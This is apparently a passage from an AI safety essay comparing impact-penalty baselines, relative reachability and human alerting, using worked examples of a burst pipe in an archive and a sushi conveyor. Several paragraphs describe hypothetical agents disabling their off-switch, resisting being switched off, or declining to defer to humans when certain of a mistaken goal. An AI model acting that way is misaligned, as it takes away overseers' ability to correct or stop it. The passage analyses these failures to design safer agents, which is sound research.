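*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) shows how a one-step comparison can hide a large loss. In its example, an agent is switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.99. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 100, and doing it one step later is worth 99. A comparison with a single noop shows a difference of only 1, although never disabling the switch would lose all 100. Turner and colleagues worried that this makes the penalty for disabling the switch too small. For the same reason, almost any delay appears to lose little as long as the agent could still act at the next step. Comparing with a longer run of noops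 corrects both errors, provided that the penalty counts losses from inaction.

An agent can also get stuck without any impact penalty. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that must choose between two first steps with nearly equal scores, with a small deduction for committing to either. Each time the robot replans, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than taking either step, so it never moves.

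### Taking small or recoverable steps

In Pindyck's model, making the cuts small did not remove the reason to wait, but renting the equipment instead of buying it would. Whether the cost can be recovered therefore matters more than the size of the cut.

This solution carries over fairly well. If the agent in the archive could turn off the water at the mains, it would save the records without drilling, and someone could turn the water back on later. A penalty that counted only losses, without discounting, would be zero. The agent would still need a reason to turn off the water, but a small task reward would be enough. A penalty on all changes would still penalize the agent for keeping the records dry.

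It is hard to judge what people can really undo. The agent may be able to turn the water back on, but patients in the hospital next door may not recover from going without it. A small first step can also lead to larger ones. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action in a long task can limit which corrections remain possible, so the harm from a mistake includes everything that follows from it. Waiting can have the same effect. An agent that misses an appeal deadline has determined the rest of the case without acting.

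### Letting a possible catastrophe override the rest

In environmental models with an unknown tipping point, the danger of crossing it can outweigh the value of waiting. Pindyck warns against confusing the effect of a possible catastrophe, which raises the average harm, with that of uncertainty by itself, which only spreads the possible harms around the same average. If the leak in the archive had a 1% chance each hour of bringing down the building, and that were as bad as losing 10,000 records, the expected loss from an hour's delay would be equivalent to 101 records instead of 1. An agent that counted both the lost records and the possible collapse would drill without any special rule about catastrophes.

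Designers might still want a special rule because they don't trust the agent's estimates. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests that an AI system could choose the action whose worst plausible consequences are least bad. It allows doing nothing as a default only "in cases where this is safe." A worst-case rule makes the choice clear when only one option could be disastrous. But if drilling might hit a gas main and waiting might bring down the building, both worst cases are terrible, and the rule doesn't account for how likely each one is.

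Using probabilities has its own danger. An agent that assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a loss of a billion has an expected loss of 1,000, enough to justify drilling through 50 walls. If its model of the world is slightly wrong, it could find such a reason for almost anything. This is a good argument for letting a feared catastrophe stop the agent more easily than it can prompt the agent to act. People would then have to prevent catastrophes caused by inaction another way, such as by giving the agent specific duties.

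### A mixture of two baselines

An agent with the inaction baseline lets the records soak, and an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the diner's sushi. A designer might hope to avoid both mistakes by mixing the baselines, using a penalty that counts only losses and puts a weight of $1-w$ on the inaction baseline and $w$ on the starting-state baseline.

In the burst-pipe example, drilling has a penalty of 1/8 under the inaction baseline and 2/8 under the starting-state baseline, so its mixed penalty is $(1+w)/8$. Doing nothing has penalties of 0 and 4/8, so its mixed penalty is $4w/8$. The agent drills when doing nothing has the larger mixed penalty, which happens when $w$ is above 1/3.

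A simplified version of the sushi example has two states, one with the dish present and one with it eaten. The agent can take the dish off the belt at no cost and put it back later. If it takes the dish, it can still reach both states, so it loses nothing under either baseline. If it lets the diner eat the dish, it can no longer reach the state with the dish present. That loss is 0 under the inaction baseline and 1/2 under the starting-state baseline, so the mixed penalty is $w/2$.

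| $w$ | Drill | Let the pipe burst | Take the dish | Let the diner eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 5/32 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The agent takes the sushi for every $w$ above 0 but saves the records only when $w$ is above 1/3, so any $w$ that makes it save the records also makes it take the sushi.

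A small penalty for the effort of acting does not help. If drilling and taking the dish each carry a penalty $k$, the agent drills when $\beta(3w-1)/8 > k$ and takes the dish when $\beta \cdot 4w/8 > k$. Since $4w$ is always greater than $3w-1$, any penalty small enough to allow the rescue by drilling also allows the agent to take the dish. The penalty would help only if interfering took much more effort than rescuing.

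A more sophisticated mixture would also fail. Suppose the pipe has a visible valve and threatens a single record, which is either dry or soaked. Closing the valve is free and can easily be undone. The states match those of the sushi problem one for one, so a penalty based on reachability alone would be the same in both cases, as it was for the orchids and the wasps.

Different weights on the states can separate them. In the burst-pipe example, the penalty can use the starting-state baseline, with a weight of 1 on states with two dry records and 0 on the rest. Drilling then has a penalty of 1 before dividing by the number of states, for the lost state with an intact wall, and doing nothing has a penalty of 2. In the sushi example, if the uneaten dish has a weight of 0, letting the diner eat has no penalty, so the agent has no reason to take the dish.

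These weights supply the knowledge of human preferences that the penalty was meant to do without. Choosing them may still be less work than writing a complete reward, since a designer could protect a few important things and give everything else a weight of zero. In larger environments, where comparing every pair of states is impractical, Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing reachability for a representative set. People might then need to judge only those states. The starting-state baseline would still give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

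### How an agent differs from a social planner

The economic models assume a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker that acts for everyone and knows what counts as a cost. The planner can compare a scrubber with a polluted lake because the model gives both a price. Relative reachability counts states instead, and the count depends on how the programmer describes the world. With $n$ records, the mixed penalty favors the rescue when $w$ is above $1/(2^n-1)$. This threshold is 1/3 for two records, and with one record no mixture makes the agent drill. If the programmer instead describes each of the two records as ten pages that can be wet or dry separately, there are 20 items and the threshold falls below one in a million, although the archive is the same.

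The planner is also uncertain only about the facts. It may not know how harmful the pollutant is, but it is right to want less harm. An agent may have the wrong goal, and more facts about the pollutant won't correct that. The correction has to come from people. This makes waiting more valuable in one respect, because people may find the mistake before the agent acts on it, which is part of the case for privileging inaction. But the agent may never be corrected if nobody is checking, however long it waits, whereas the planner learns as time passes.

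In Kolstad's problem, nobody else will build the scrubber if the authority doesn't, but an agent usually works among people who can also act. Their presence can reduce the expected loss from waiting, as the chance $q$ did in the archive. An agent that assumes only it can help will intervene too often, but one that assumes help is coming may wait too long, especially if people think the agent is dealing with the problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Kosoy (2021) in which the agent can hand any decision to a human, and the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. If the human would have fixed the leak, an agent that let the records soak would fall short of the reference.

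Finally, the planner protects the options of the society it acts for, while relative reachability counts what the agent can reach. When the agent takes the sushi, it keeps both of its own options, but the diner loses the option to eat. An agent could also lock the archive and keep the key without losing any of its own options.

A penalty could instead count the options people have. Taking the dish would then count as a loss to the diner, and letting the records soak would count as a loss to the archivist if the archivist could no longer read them. But the diner also loses an option by eating the dish, since it can't be eaten twice. The penalty would have to exclude losses that people choose for themselves, so the agent would need to know who chose what and whether they understood the choice. The penalty would also have to handle conflicts between people's options, such as a homeowner's and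 a burglar's. This approach seems more promising than mixing baselines, but it replaces a simple calculation with a model of other people that is difficult to build.

### Alerting a human

Most of these differences make it useful for the agent to ask someone. A message takes little effort to send, and people can ignore it if it was unnecessary. It also gets information from the people who own the options at stake and know what they want.

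Suppose the records are equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, drilling costs 40, and the archivist knows which is true. Drilling without asking costs 40, and doing nothing loses records worth 50 on average. If the agent sends a message that costs 1 and always gets an answer in time, it drills only when the records are valuable, and its expected cost, including the message, is 21. Asking has the same kind of value as Arrow and Fisher's option, except that the agent seeks the information instead of waiting for it to arrive.

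The result depends on how likely an answer is and on what the agent does without one:

| Chance of an answer in time | Ask, otherwise do nothing | Ask, otherwise drill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 21 |
| 50% | 36 | 31 |
| 25% | 43.5 | 36 |
| 0% | 51 | 41 |

If the agent does nothing when nobody replies, asking first is better than drilling right away only when the chance of an answer is above about 37%. If it will drill when nobody replies, asking first is better whenever the chance is above 5%. The second plan works only if there is still time to drill after waiting for a reply. A car heading for a bend has no time to wait, so its designers need to decide in advance what it should do.

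Research on deference shows when an agent has a reason to ask a human. In the off-switch game, a robot can act or let a human decide whether it should. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), five statistics about the robot's beliefs and the human's irrationality are enough to determine what it will do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares acting, doing nothing and deferring, and finds that deferring is best when the human is rational and the agent is uncertain. If the agent has no uncertainty, deferring to a rational human only leads to the better of acting and doing nothing, which the agent could have chosen itself. An agent that is certain about a mistaken goal therefore sees no benefit in asking, although people would benefit most if it did.

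*When to Ask for Help* (2022) combines requests for human help with a penalty for irreversible states. The method values every action that leads to an irreversible state below every action that leads to a reversible one. Unlike an inaction baseline, this can penalize doing nothing. But when the pipe is about to burst, drilling and doing nothing both lead to irreversible states, so the method gives both the same low value. The agent can learn to avoid such a situation, or to ask for help before it arises.

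Alerts also become less useful as agents send more of them. If 100 agents each send ten alerts a day and each alert takes a person five minutes to handle, the alerts create more than 80 hours of work a day. People will stop reading most of them, so urgent warnings will also be less likely to get an answer. An agent could send alerts only about irreversible losses that people still have time to prevent, but it would need to know which losses people care about.

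*Designing for Doubt* adds a reason to send a message even when the agent is fairly sure what to do. An agent that silently acts, or silently does nothing, leaves no record of what it assumed and gives nobody a chance to object. If the agent in the archive reports both the leak and its plan to leave the wall alone, the archivist can overrule it before the records get wet.
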